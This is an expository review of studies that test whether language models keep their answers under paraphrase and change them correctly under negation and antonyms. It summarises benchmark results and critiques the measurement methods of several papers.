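Kostić and colleagues conclude that language models rely more on surface word patterns than on abstract linguistic competence. But one of their examples suggests that part of the drop in MMLU scores comes from replacing words in established names. The original question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives are more imperative to survival than others, and the correct option is "Hierarchy of needs". The synonym version changes this to "Ladder of necessities", and changes the wrong option "Expectancy-value" to "Anticipation-benefit". Because "Hierarchy of needs" is the name of Maslow's theory, a psychology student might also hesitate over the reworded option.

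Kostić and colleagues instructed Llama to keep technical terms, but it evidently did not always do so, and they report no human check of the rewrites. The SQuAD results support the suspicion. Llama was told to keep the words of the answer on that dataset, and synonyms did only slightly more damage than changes of structure. On MMLU, where synonyms could also replace words in the answer options, they did nearly five times as much damage as changes of structure.

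Larger models lost more points on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss, partly because the smallest models already scored close to chance. Llama-3.2-1B scored 25.7% on the original questions, about what guessing gives with four options, and lost 0.9 points. It is fairer to compare how much of its score above 25% each model lost. GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3-4B both lost 9.7 points, but this was 16% of the score above 25% for GPT-OSS-120b, the much larger model, and 24% for Qwen3-4B. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models tended to lose less even in absolute points.

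Rewording changed the models' scores more than their ranking. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.98 between the original and synonym versions of MMLU, 0.93 for SQuAD and 0.89 for AMEGA. MMLU is therefore still mostly reliable for identifying the best model, but SQuAD and AMEGA are less reliable for ranking models with similar scores.

### Checked paraphrases

Faghih and colleagues designed their study to find changes in individual answers that may not show up in overall accuracy, and they took more care to keep the meaning fixed.

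1. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote several paraphrases of each question, with instructions to vary the structure or the tone.
2. A program discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original.
3. GPT-4.1-mini checked that each remaining paraphrase asked for exactly the same information.
4. A second model checked that the original entailed the paraphrase and the paraphrase entailed the original.

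Five people then judged about 1,250 of the pairs, and agreed with this procedure in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models on four sets of questions. SimpleQA contains factual questions, TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and GSM8K and MATH-500 contain mathematics problems. The models ran with deterministic decoding, which removes randomness from the choice of words. The researchers compared each model's result on the original question with its most frequent result across all wordings.

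| Model and questions | Correct, original wording | Correct, most frequent result | Original differs from most frequent | More than one result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| Llama-3 8B, GSM8K | 77.8% | 74.5% | 13.7% | 34.0% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 16.9% | 23.1% | 39.2% |

In the last row, accuracy did not change, although the original wording gave an unusual result on almost a quarter of the questions.

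Some of these differences are between a wrong answer and no answer, because a result on the factual questions could be correct, incorrect or "not attempted". Qwen-3 1.7B got 1.1% of SimpleQA right with the original wording and 0.6% by its most frequent result, yet the two results differed on 21.8% of questions. At most 1.7 points of that can involve a correct answer, so the rest must be switches between answering wrongly and declining to answer. Those switches still matter to a user, but they don't show that the model knows a fact under one wording and not under another.

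Some of the inconsistency also came from paraphrases that did not mean quite the same as the original question. When Faghih and colleagues kept only the GSM8K paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted, agreement with the human judgements rose from 92.4% to about 97.7%. The share of questions whose original wording gave a different result from the most frequent one fell from 3.09% to 1.98% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.66% to 1.35% for GPT-4.1-mini, but only from 13.68% to 13.10% for Llama-3 8B. The overall pattern still holds, as they say, but a third to a half of the apparent inconsistency disappeared for the best models, so the quality of the paraphrases matters more as models improve.

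Faghih and colleagues also counted how often a model was right on every wording of a question, and how often it was right on at least one, which they take as evidence that it has the knowledge. For some models, the at-least-one figure was about 30 points above ordinary accuracy. They argue that a lucky guess is very unlikely when the model can write any answer. This is convincing for a question such as "What is the capital of France?", where a guess could be any of thousands of cities, but less so for TruthfulQA, where the choice is often between the truth and one popular mistake, and the model has eight or nine attempts to guess correctly.

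If a model can answer a question correctly but doesn't do so reliably, having it paraphrase the question first might help. With this method, six of seven models gave more correct answers on part of SimpleQA. But GPT-3.5 mostly just guessed more often, with correct answers rising from 9.2% to 12.3% and incorrect ones from 39.5% to 68.2%. GPT-4.1 is better evidence that the method helps, because its correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% while its incorrect ones barely changed.

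The newest models in this study date from spring 2025, so its figures are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models were more consistent, and so were models that wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering.

### Consistent but wrong

An invariance test doesn't measure whether answers are correct, so a classifier that calls every review "positive" passes it perfectly. Some real models seem to behave similarly. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks with about 53,000 questions. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question, and the answer options stayed the same. On average, a model gave different answers to different wordings of 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

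They then compared each model's accuracy with the proportion of questions on which it always gave the same answer. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the correlation was −0.51, so less accurate models tended to be more consistent. Among larger models it was 0.79, so consistency tended to rise with accuracy.

Lunardi and colleagues suggest that weak models repeat the same answer because they understand little of the question, but say that this does not explain why the models that change their answers least are also wrong most often. A likely explanation is in their table of accuracies, where six of the small models have almost identical scores on all six benchmarks, such as 22% on the first, 25% on the second and 23% on the third. Six different models are unlikely to match so closely unless they nearly always chose the same option number. Such a model is right about a quarter of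 the time and almost never changes its answer, and six of them would be enough to lower the correlation between consistency and accuracy considerably.

The positive correlation among larger models is partly a matter of arithmetic. Each question has one correct option, so two wordings can get different answers only if at least one of the answers is wrong. If a model's accuracy is a on one wording and b on the other, then

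disagreement ≤ (1 − a) + (1 − b)

If a model is 95% accurate on both the original questions and their paraphrases, at most 10% of its answers can differ between the two. At 80% accuracy, the limit is 40%, which is the inconsistency in the ten-item example by Jang and colleagues. At 25%, anywhere from none to all of the answers can differ. We therefore need to know a model's accuracy before we can infer anything about its understanding from high consistency.

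Lunardi and colleagues did not have people check the paraphrases. The number of different answers per question rose steadily as they added paraphrases, which they take as a sign that the paraphrases are good. But adding an answer to a set can never reduce the number of different answers in it, so even bad paraphrases would tend to produce this pattern. The average accuracy, which was 54% on both the first and the fifth paraphrase, is slightly more reassuring.

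Most models did better on the original wording than on the paraphrases. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 did better and only one did worse. This may be because they had seen the original questions during training. Lunardi and colleagues found weak evidence for this, since older benchmarks tended to have more models that did better on the original wording, but with only six benchmarks the correlation was not significant. Faghih and colleagues object that models often fail on the original wording but succeed on a paraphrase, which memorisation would not explain. Both can be true, since a model may have memorised some questions and respond erratically to others.

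### A model's disagreement with itself

To separate the effect of wording from random noise, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, compared rewording a prompt with repeating it unchanged. They studied judges, which are language models that grade the output of other models, and tested 25 of them on 880 items from collections that people had already labelled:

- **Factuality** (250 items): is a statement true?
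- **Coherence** (250 items): how well does a summary hold together, from 1 to 5?
- **Relevance** (250 items): which of two passages better answers a query?
- **Preference** (130 items): which of two responses is better?

Each item came with two instructions that differed only in wording. One factuality instruction begins "Is this statement factually correct?" and another begins "Is the following statement accurate?" Both ask for "yes" or "no". (Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of the test, partly because one of its instructions reversed what "yes" meant.)

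Each judge saw every item four times, twice with each instruction. The measure is

difference = (agreement between the two wordings) − (agreement between repeats of one wording)

A negative number means that rewording lowered agreement more than asking again in the same words did. The table lists the numbers for coherence. Claude Haiku 4.5 appears twice because Bellibatlu and colleagues also ran it inside an agent harness, a program that wraps the model and here sent it the items in batches of fifty.

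| Judge | Two wordings | Same wording repeated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.644 | 0.974 | −0.330 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.616 | 0.670 | −0.054 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, directly | 0.792 | 0.998 | −0.206 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, in the harness | 0.560 | 0.684 | −0.124 |

Rewording accounts for about 33 points of Llama's disagreement but only about 5 points of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek changed its rating on 38.4% of items when the prompt was reworded, but it also changed its rating on 33% when the prompt was exactly the same. Without subtracting that baseline, DeepSeek would look slightly more sensitive to wording than Llama, which changed its rating on 35.6% of items.

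DeepSeek and all but one of the judges ran at temperature zero, which should remove random choices. So this setting does not guarantee identical answers, at least for models accessed through a company's servers. Other paraphrase studies that rely on it may still include some noise.

The subtraction has a problem of its own, which the two rows for Haiku show. In the harness, Haiku agreed with itself less in both columns, yet its difference shrank from −0.206 to −0.124, as if it had become less sensitive to wording. We can see why in the case of a yes/no question. Suppose a judge says "yes" with probability p under the first wording and q under the second. Then

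agreement between wordings = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

average agreement between repeats = ½[p² + (1 − p)² + q² + (1 − q)²]

and subtracting the second from the first leaves −(p − q)².

Suppose the judge answers "yes" to the first wording with probability p = 0.7 and to the second with probability q = 0.3. Its answers to the two wordings agree 42% of the time, and its answers to repeats of the same wording agree 58% of the time, so the difference is −0.16. If the same judge always gave its more likely answer, it would answer "yes" every time to the first wording and "no" every time to the second, and the difference would be −1. The underlying probabilities are the same in both cases, but choosing answers at random makes the measured effect about a sixth as large.

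Removing all randomness can also hide an effect. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.6, a judge that always gives its more likely answer answers "yes" both times, so the measured difference is zero. Bellibatlu and colleagues make a similar point about their two-answer tasks, where a less confident "yes" still counts as perfect agreement.

To handle noisy judges, they draw no conclusions when repeats agree less than 90% of the time, which excludes 11 of 98 results. This only partly solves the problem. On factuality, Haiku's repeats agreed 91% of the time in the harness, just above the cutoff, and its difference was −0.010, compared with −0.044 when they reached it directly. Another solution, which takes more computation, is to ask many times and compare how often each answer comes up. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite work by Yagubyan, who repeated each evaluation fifty times and found that switching to an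 equivalent instruction changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases. That study covered only two judges from one company.

The next table gives the averages for the results that passed the 90% limit. Bellibatlu and colleagues treated anything smaller than 0.02 as unimportant in practice.

| Task | Possible answers | Average difference | Reliably larger than 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 to 5 | −0.181 | yes |
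| Factuality | yes or no | −0.057 | yes |
| Preference | A or B | −0.045 | not established |
| Relevance | A or B | −0.034 | not established |

Seven of the 25 judges came from one company, and models from the same company share training data and methods, so they may also share a sensitivity. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore grouped the judges by the company that trained them, which made the estimates less certain. If the judges were independent, the last column would contain four "yes" entries.

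Coherence does worst largely because it has five possible answers instead of two. Merging ratings of 4 and 5 into "high" and the others into "low" reduced the average loss from 0.181 to 0.074. Most of the disagreements were also only one point apart, and a rating that moves from 4 to 3 when someone rewords the instruction is a much milder fault than one that moves from 5 to 1.

The judges varied greatly in consistency, and size did not fully explain the differences. Among three Qwen 3 models, the one with 32 billion parameters was no more consistent overall than the one with 14 billion. One of the newest judges, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was the most stable of the 16 whose results all passed the limit, losing 0.062 on coherence and less than 0.02 on each of the other tasks. An older Gemini Flash model lost 0.298 on coherence. But newer models were not always more stable, since the recent Llama 4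 Scout was the least stable of the 16.

The study included no OpenAI models. No person or independent model checked whether the two instructions in each of the 40 pairs require the same judgement. "Accurate" and "factually correct" are close in meaning, but a strict reader might call a statement factually correct yet too imprecise to be accurate.

### The scoring objection

In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua and others argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score answers. Bellibatlu and colleagues summarise the argument.

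Rigid answer matching can make a consistent model look inconsistent. Suppose a program marks an answer as correct only if it is exactly "Canberra". If the model answers "Canberra" to the original question and "It's Canberra" to a paraphrase, the program records a change from right to wrong, although the model gave the same answer both times.

In scoring by probability, the program picks the most probable option instead of letting the model write an answer. If the model would have begun its answer with "The answer is", all the options may have low probabilities, and a small change of wording can alter which one is most probable. Hua and others report that scores vary much less between prompts when a language model judges the answers instead.

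The objection has some force against the studies above. Lunardi and colleagues scored models by their most probable next token, and the six models with nearly identical scores may simply not have followed the answer format. Kostić and colleagues scored SQuAD in several ways, which allows a rough check. Averaged over the 23 models, synonyms cost 4.2 points when the answer had to match exactly, but only 1.8 points on a measure that gives credit for similar meaning. (The second measure also gives partial credit to many wrong answers, which compresses its scale, so rigid matching may not account for the whole gap.)

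Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that replacing the scoring program with a judge only moves the problem, because scores will still vary if the judge's verdicts depend on how its instructions are worded. Their results show that this happens. They also argue that the objection doesn't apply to their own estimates because their judges choose from a small, fixed set of answers. This argument is most convincing for coherence, where rewording had the largest effect even though no judge gave an unreadable answer more than 0.8% of the time.

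The results of Faghih and colleagues are harder to explain by this objection, because their models wrote free-form answers. For the factual questions, four language models graded each answer, and a grade counted only if at least three agreed. For mathematics, a program treated equivalent numbers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same. Even with the strictest paraphrases, Llama-3 8B's result on the original wording differed from its most frequent result on 13.1% of the GSM8K problems. Format differences probably cannot account for that many. For GPT-4.1 the figure was 2.0%, small enough that a few flawed paraphrases or grading errors could explain much of it.

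## Testing whether answers change under opposites and negation

A sensitivity test changes the meaning of an input and checks whether the answer changes as it should. The tester usually replaces a word with its opposite, adds "not", or does both.

### The logical negation property

A statement is true exactly when its negation is false:

p is true if and only if ¬p is false

Jang, Mtumbuka and Lukasiewicz (2022) argue in *Beyond Distributional Hypothesis* that a trustworthy model has to respect what they call the logical negation property, by giving different answers to inputs with opposite meanings. For example, a model that accepts "The fish is alive" should reject "The fish is not alive".

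Contradictory sentences have opposite truth values by definition. Contraries such as "The soup is hot" and "The soup is cold" can't both be true, but they can both be false. Adding "not" to a sentence doesn't always produce its contradictory. Jang and colleagues left out sentences such as "Some adults are immature" because "Some adults are not immature" can be true at the same time.

Earlier tests had used only words like "not" and "no". Jang and colleagues added synonyms and antonyms, and gave BERT and similar models three kinds of task:

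- **Negated facts.** The model fills the gap in a sentence such as "A bird cannot ___", where "fly" counts as an error. There were 3,360 of these.
- **Word retrieval.** The model completes a sentence such as "Happy is the synonym of ___" or "Demand is an antonym of ___". An antonym is an error in the first sentence and a synonym is an error in the second. There were about 27,000 of these.
- **Recognition.** A small classifier reads the model's vectors for two words and labels the words as synonyms or antonyms. Only the classifier learns from the examples.

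On negated facts, the models' first choice was wrong in 4% to 16% of cases, and the larger version of each model did worse than the smaller one. In the recognition task, accuracy with BERT's vectors was about 54%, close to guessing, and the best model reached 73%. When Jang and colleagues trained the whole model on the task, accuracy rose to between 81% and 95%.

In word retrieval, the models made errors on 41.9% of antonym queries but only 1.4% of synonym queries. At least part of this gap comes from the scoring, so it doesn't necessarily show that the models knew synonyms better than antonyms. They often just copied the word in the query, which counts as an error only for antonym queries. "Demand is an antonym of demand" is scored as an error, but the useless answer "Happy is the synonym of happy" is not, because "happy" is not an antonym of itself.

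On average, the six models copied in 37.5% of synonym queries and 37.2% of antonym queries. Excluding copies, the error rate on antonym queries falls from 41.9% to about 5%, so the gap between the two kinds of query is weak evidence about the models' vocabulary. The nearly equal copying rates are more informative, because changing "synonym" to "antonym" should have changed the answer and often didn't.

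Jang and colleagues blamed learning from context, which gives these models little information about how opposites such as "boy" and "girl" differ. They added a training step called meaning-matching, in which the model is given a word and a definition and decides whether they match. They used about 150,000 definitions, with ten false pairings for every word. The table shows the percentage of errors before and after this training.

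| Model and task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, negated facts | 13.3 | 11.4 |
| BERT-large, word retrieval | 36.7 | 18.9 |
| RoBERTa-large, negated facts | 15.7 | 6.6 |
| RoBERTa-large, word retrieval | 27.9 | 22.1 |

Much of the improvement in word retrieval came from copying the query word less often. For BERT-large, copying fell from 40.3% of queries to 19.6%. When asked for an antonym of "question", the model now gave "answer" instead of "question". The extra training step did not hurt performance on seven general language tasks. But it helped small models only slightly, and one of them got worse at recognising antonyms, probably because it lost some of what it had learned before.

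Models that generate text had similar problems. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) summarises a study by Truong and others (2023) that tested GPT-3 and related models on six negation benchmarks. The models often ignored negation, and larger ones did no better or even did worse. Only models further trained to follow instructions did not show this pattern.

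### Two changes that cancel out

Replacing "guilty" with "innocent" reverses the meaning of "I'm guilty", and adding "not" reverses it again, so "I'm not innocent" means roughly the same as "I'm guilty". *It Is Not Easy To Detect Paraphrases* (Vahtola, Creutz and Tiedemann, 2022) uses this to build a test called SemAntoNeg. Given "I'm guilty", a model has to choose the paraphrase from "I'm innocent", "I'm not guilty" and "I'm not innocent". The right answer makes both changes to the input and each wrong answer makes only one, so a model that relies on shared words will choose badly.

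The test has 788 groups of four such sentences. Each sentence serves once as the input, which gives 3,152 items. Vahtola and colleagues tested 114 sentence encoders, counting the option with the highest cosine similarity to the input as each encoder's choice. Random guessing would score 33.3%.

| What the encoder's training aimed at | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| General use | 1.9% | 81.2% |
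| Detecting paraphrases | 0.03% | 79.9% |
| Matching human similarity ratings | 58.7% | 83.3% |
| Natural language inference | 66.6% | 93.6% |

The most downloaded encoder in the library that Vahtola and colleagues used scored 1.9%. It could score that far below chance only by choosing a sentence with the opposite meaning almost every time. The encoders in the last row did best. They had been trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Vahtola and colleagues suggest that the training data contained many negations.

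People interpret "That is not bad" as weaker praise than "That is good". The test's requirement is still correct, because "not bad" only has to be closer to "good" than "bad" and "not good" are.

### Questions with "not" in them

SemAntoNeg measures embeddings, whereas *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether current language models change their answers when a question is negated. For example, "What is the capital of Spain?" becomes "What is not the capital of Spain?", making "Paris" a correct answer instead of "Madrid". The researchers took questions about facts, logic puzzles and pictures from six datasets and negated them with "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". They kept about half of the resulting 105,048 pairs for the final evaluation.

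The test used only questions that a model had answered correctly without the negation. It measured how often the model gave the same answer to the negated version and, when the answer changed, whether the new one was of the right kind, such as a city.

| Model | Same answer repeated | New answers of the right kind |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.4% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% | 95.3% |
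| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.1% | 96.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% | 95.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% | 96.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.1% | 87.2% |

Among the open models, the higher the probability of the original answer, the more often the model repeated it when the question was negated. Repetition was also more likely because each model tended to favour certain answers to negated questions. For example, a model that usually answers "Paris" when asked what is not the capital of some country is likely to give the same answer for France, where it is wrong.

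### How the negation takes effect

Yoon and colleagues then examined four open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, to see how "not" changes an answer. They started with cases where adding "not" changed the answer correctly. Their main method was to run the model on a question with and without "not", copy part of the internal activity from one run into the other, and measure how far the preference between the two answers moved.

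Let g be the log-probability of "Paris" minus that of "Madrid". The measure is

shift = (g on the negated question − g after the intervention) / (g on the negated question − g on the original question)

If g is −6 on the original question, 2 on the negated one and 0 after the intervention, the shift is (2 − 0)/(2 + 6), or 25%. A shift of 100% would restore the original preference completely.

In Gemma 3 12B, the negation seems to work in these steps:

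1. In the early layers, "not" affects the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of".
2. In the middle layers, those words affect the last position in the prompt, where the model predicts its answer. The direct route from "not" to that position matters very little, with a shift of only 1.3%.
3. The vector at the last position moves in much the same direction whatever the question is about. The average cosine between one question's movement and the mean movement is 0.85.
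4. Some attention heads then pay less attention to "Spain", so they retrieve "Madrid" less strongly. Others pay more attention to "the capital of", which supports city names in general.
5. Certain neurons in the feed-forward layers, the parts of the network between attention steps, raise particular candidates such as "Paris".

Yoon and colleagues tested this account by either subtracting the average movement from the vector at the last position or resetting selected components to their values on the original question. The table shows how often each intervention brought back the original answer in Gemma 3 12B. Without any intervention, the original answer came back in 4.6% of cases.

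| Intervention on the negated question | Original answer returns | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the average movement | 41.8% | 24.6% |
| Reset five attention heads | 37.4% | 21.4% |
| Reset 256 neurons | 43.6% | 24.7% |
| Reset the heads and the neurons | 56.3% | 35.2% |

Resetting the same number of randomly chosen heads and neurons produced a shift of only 2.2%, so the selected ones clearly contribute. Other parts of the model must contribute too, since the new answer remained in over 40% of cases. The first step in the table also works less well in other models. Subtracting the average movement raised the rate from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5 9B and made no difference in Llama 3.1 8B at the layer used for this comparison.

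When the model wrongly repeated its answer, the same changes occurred but were weaker. In one head, attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model handled the negation correctly, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed. Doubling the change in the 256 neurons corrected about two-fifths of the failures, mainly by making the original answer much less probable. The alternative also became slightly less probable.

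Yoon and colleagues conclude that models fail because they suppress the original answer, whereas people are thought to use it to work out what to exclude. The evidence for weak suppression is good. The contrast with people is less secure because it rests on published theories of how people understand negation, and the study didn't compare the models with people answering these questions. They also checked whether the heads that retrieve "Madrid" support it more strongly when the model fails. They found no sign of this in any of the four models, so the link between confidence and repetition remains unexplained at the level of individual heads.

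### Training a stronger correction

If the correction has the right direction but is too weak, training could amplify it. Yoon and colleagues do this with Adaptive Logit Inversion Training. A logit is the score a model gives each possible next token before turning the scores into probabilities. The method computes target scores

target = original + β × (negated − original)

where "original" and "negated" are the logits for the two versions of the question. With β = 1, the target is what the model already does. The program chooses the smallest β for which some other token beats the original answer by as much as the original answer used to lead, up to a maximum β of 20.

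For example, suppose the original question gives "Madrid" a score of 10 and "Paris" 6, and the negated question gives them 8 and 7. The negation has moved the scores the right way, but "Madrid" still wins. Its original lead was 4, so the target must put "Paris" ahead by 4:

(6 + β) − (10 − 2β) = 4

This gives β = 8/3, and the target scores are about 4.7 for "Madrid" and 8.7 for "Paris". A more confident answer gets a stronger correction. If "Madrid" had started at 12 and fallen to 10, its lead would have been 6 and β would have been 4.

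Gemma 3 12B was trained on one of the six datasets and tested on the other five. Three standard methods served as comparisons: unlikelihood training, which makes the original answer less probable; supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to produce a given alternative; and preference optimisation, which teaches it to prefer that alternative to the original. "Variety" is the share of answers other than the most common one.

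| Training | Answer changed | Right kind of answer | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| Adaptive Logit Inversion Training | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Unlikelihood training | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| Preference optimisation | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

The standard methods each changed more answers than the new method, but after preference optimisation nearly half of the new answers were of the wrong kind, and after supervised fine-tuning the model often gave the same few answers. The new method avoided both problems, and the model's average on four general benchmarks fell only slightly, from 78.0 to 77.7.

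Yoon and colleagues also report results separately for questions whose original answer is the one the model favours under negation and for all other questions. After the new training, answers changed in 40.2% of the first group and 67.1% of the second, and no average of those two figures can reach 85.0%. In addition, each negated question contains only one negation, so a model could do well by learning to change its answer whenever "not" appears, but it would then go wrong on questions with two negations.

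### Whether "What is not the capital of Spain?" is fair

Almost anything is a correct answer to "What is not the capital of Spain?", so people rarely have a reason to ask it. Someone who got it in a text message might assume that "not" was a mistake and reply "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Luna to screen their questions for whether they were grammatical, not whether they sounded natural.

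*Context Matters* (Gubelmann and Handschuh, 2022) makes a similar objection to older tests in which models completed "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". People sometimes say that birds cannot fly, for instance when looking at ostriches, writing a multiple-choice exam or being sarcastic. They hardly ever say that birds cannot breastfeed, although that is true. A model that predicts "fly" may therefore be correctly predicting what people write.

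Their own test supplies the missing context, as in "Jessica is a printer who doesn't like to draw. However, she does like to ___." Here "draw" is wrong in any situation. To make the test difficult, they chose verbs for the first sentence that the model predicted as likely for Jessica. They describe their results as much more optimistic than those of earlier studies.

The results of Yoon and colleagues don't settle whether current models treat "not" as a mistake in the question. Models repeat their original answer more often when they are more confident in it, which fits that explanation, since the question looks stranger to someone who is certain about Madrid. But when models do change their answers, they nearly always choose something of the right kind, so they can interpret the question literally. A simple check would be to compare the question with "Name a city that is not the capital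 of Spain". This is a natural request in a quiz, so a model that still answered "Madrid" could not be assuming a mistake. Without that comparison, the rates of 37% to 71% measure how often models fail to follow the literal wording, which may be more often than they misunderstand negation.

Odd questions cannot explain every failure, because models also fail on ordinary instructions not to do something. Hasan and colleagues cite an audit by Elkins and Chun (2026) in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prohibition used a simple negation.

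### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

Hasan and colleagues encountered the problem of interpretation in yes/no questions. They tested 29 models on 14,320 prompts about what follows from statements containing "probably", "might" and "must". One prompt states that Savir must be at the party, then asks, "Is it true that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" The correct answer is "yes", but it changes to "no" if the question begins "Is it incorrect that" instead.

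"Is it not correct that" should also get "no" if taken literally. But Hasan and colleagues point out that speakers often use such a question to invite agreement, which makes "yes" the natural reply. They compared the two forms, together with "invalid" and "not valid".

| Model | Accuracy, "incorrect" or "invalid" | Accuracy, "not correct" or "not valid" | "Yes" answers, first form | "Yes" answers, second form |
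|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 23.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% | 9.9% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2% | 29.8% | 23.8% | 58.3% |
| Average of all 29 | 52.3% | 33.6% | | |

If "not correct" merely made a model's answers random, the model would score about 50%. Sonnet scored 17.5%, so about 82.5% of its answers would be right if the question meant "Isn't it correct that", which is slightly better than its score on the unambiguous form. The same is true of the next three models in the table. For all four, the drop mostly reflects a different interpretation of the question, one that many English speakers share.

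This doesn't explain why average accuracy was 56.5% on "Is it not probable that" but 29.2% on "Does it not follow that". Both phrases can invite agreement, and it is not clear why the models would treat one as a request for agreement more readily than the other.

Many of the weaker models also tended to give the same answer whatever the question. The smallest Qwen 3 model almost always answered "yes", so on questions without negation it got 99.7% of the valid inferences right but only 3% of the invalid ones. Only nine of the 29 models did better than chance both when the answer should be "yes" and when it should be "no". Ten did so on questions without negation, so negation was not the main reason so few succeeded. Hasan and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could, so their results describe the models' immediate answers.

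### Stacked negations

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested invariance and sensitivity together. They wrote 350 families of five questions, each with a base question and four variations. The family about cats includes these:

- "Is it true that cats are mammals?" (yes)
- "Is it NOT the case that it is NOT true that cats are mammals?" (yes)
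- The second question with one more negation added (no)

A model passes a family only if all five answers are correct. GPT-5.4 answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but passed 86.6% of the families. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini did equally well on the base questions but passed only 60.3%, while o4-mini, an older model built for reasoning, passed 96.9%.

Part of the gap comes from the strict scoring. A model that made independent errors on 1.1% of all questions would pass 0.989⁵, or 94.6%, of the families. The variations therefore account for a loss of about 8 points for GPT-5.4, rather than 12, and 34 points for GPT-5.4-mini.

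GPT-5.4 did worst on the 50 families with nested negation, such as the one about cats, and passed only half of them. With so few families, the margin of error is about 14 points either way. GPT-5.4 missed the base question or the variation that reverses the answer in only about five of all 350 families. So at least 20 of the 25 failures with nested negation must be failures of invariance, in which GPT-5.4 missed a variation whose answer should have stayed the same.

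The ambiguity of "Is it not correct that" may explain some of the failures. If "Is it not the case that" is read as a request for agreement, then "Is it not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals?" is a request to agree that cats are not mammals, and "no" is a sensible reply. GPT-5.4 passed 94% of these families when Gu and Chen set it to reason at length before answering, so it can work out the literal meaning under those conditions.

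The same setting reduced GPT-5.4's score on questions about "all" and "some" from 92% to 20%. The model answered "cannot be determined" 119 times on these questions, and Gu and Chen counted every one as an error. They describe this as excessive caution about valid inferences, but some of these answers might be defensible, depending on the exact questions. In modern logic, "All unicorns are white" does not imply "Some unicorns are white", because the first is true and the second is false if there are no unicorns. A model that reasons carefully could be marked wrong for this reason, but its answer would still be an error if the question said that the things exist.

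### When ignoring synonyms means ignoring antonyms

To make a model consistent, a developer might train it to keep its answer when a synonym replaces a word. Chen and others wrote in 2022 that a model trained this way may also learn to ignore antonyms, and they proposed a balanced form of training to prevent this.

The invented word counts for "hot", "warm" and "cold" show how the problem can arise. "Hot" had a cosine of 0.89 with "warm" and 0.96 with "cold", so the distances, measured as one minus the cosine, are 0.11 and 0.04. Suppose that training makes a classifier smooth, meaning that its probability p of answering "yes" can change by at most L times the distance between two words:

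|p(u) − p(w)| ≤ L × (1 − cos(u, w))

To ensure that replacing "hot" with "warm" changes p by no more than 0.1, we need L = 0.1/0.11, or about 0.91. But then replacing "hot" with "cold" can change p by at most 0.91 × 0.04, or about 0.036. If the classifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for "Is the soup hot?", it must give "yes" a probability of at least 0.86 for "Is the soup cold?"

The conflict disappears if the classifier can be smooth in some directions and not in others. If one number in a word's vector represents polarity, the classifier's output can depend on that number alone. Training on both synonym and antonym swaps encourages this because the correct answer changes with the antonyms. Synonym swaps alone don't, since they leave the polarity unchanged.

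Vahtola and colleagues suggest that paraphrase data emphasise synonyms and so teach a model little about antonyms and negation. The encoders they tested fit this account fairly well. A version of BERT trained on natural language inference scored 87.4% on SemAntoNeg but 75.9% on a standard paraphrase test, where models trained for the purpose exceed 90%. But paraphrase training doesn't always leave a model insensitive to opposites. One paraphrase encoder scored 19.4% on SemAntoNeg, while a later version trained on far more examples scored 68.4%.

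Training a model to handle negation can make it worse at other tasks. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025), an encoder trained only on negated sentences became much worse at ordinary search.

Gu and Chen's results allow an indirect check of larger models. Double negation should leave the answer unchanged, while their "negation flip" should reverse it. The table gives the percentage of families in which a model answered both the base question and the variation correctly.

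| Model | Double negation | Negation flip |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0 | 99.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0 | 98.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.1 | 98.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.1 | 96.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 84.6 | 94.6 |

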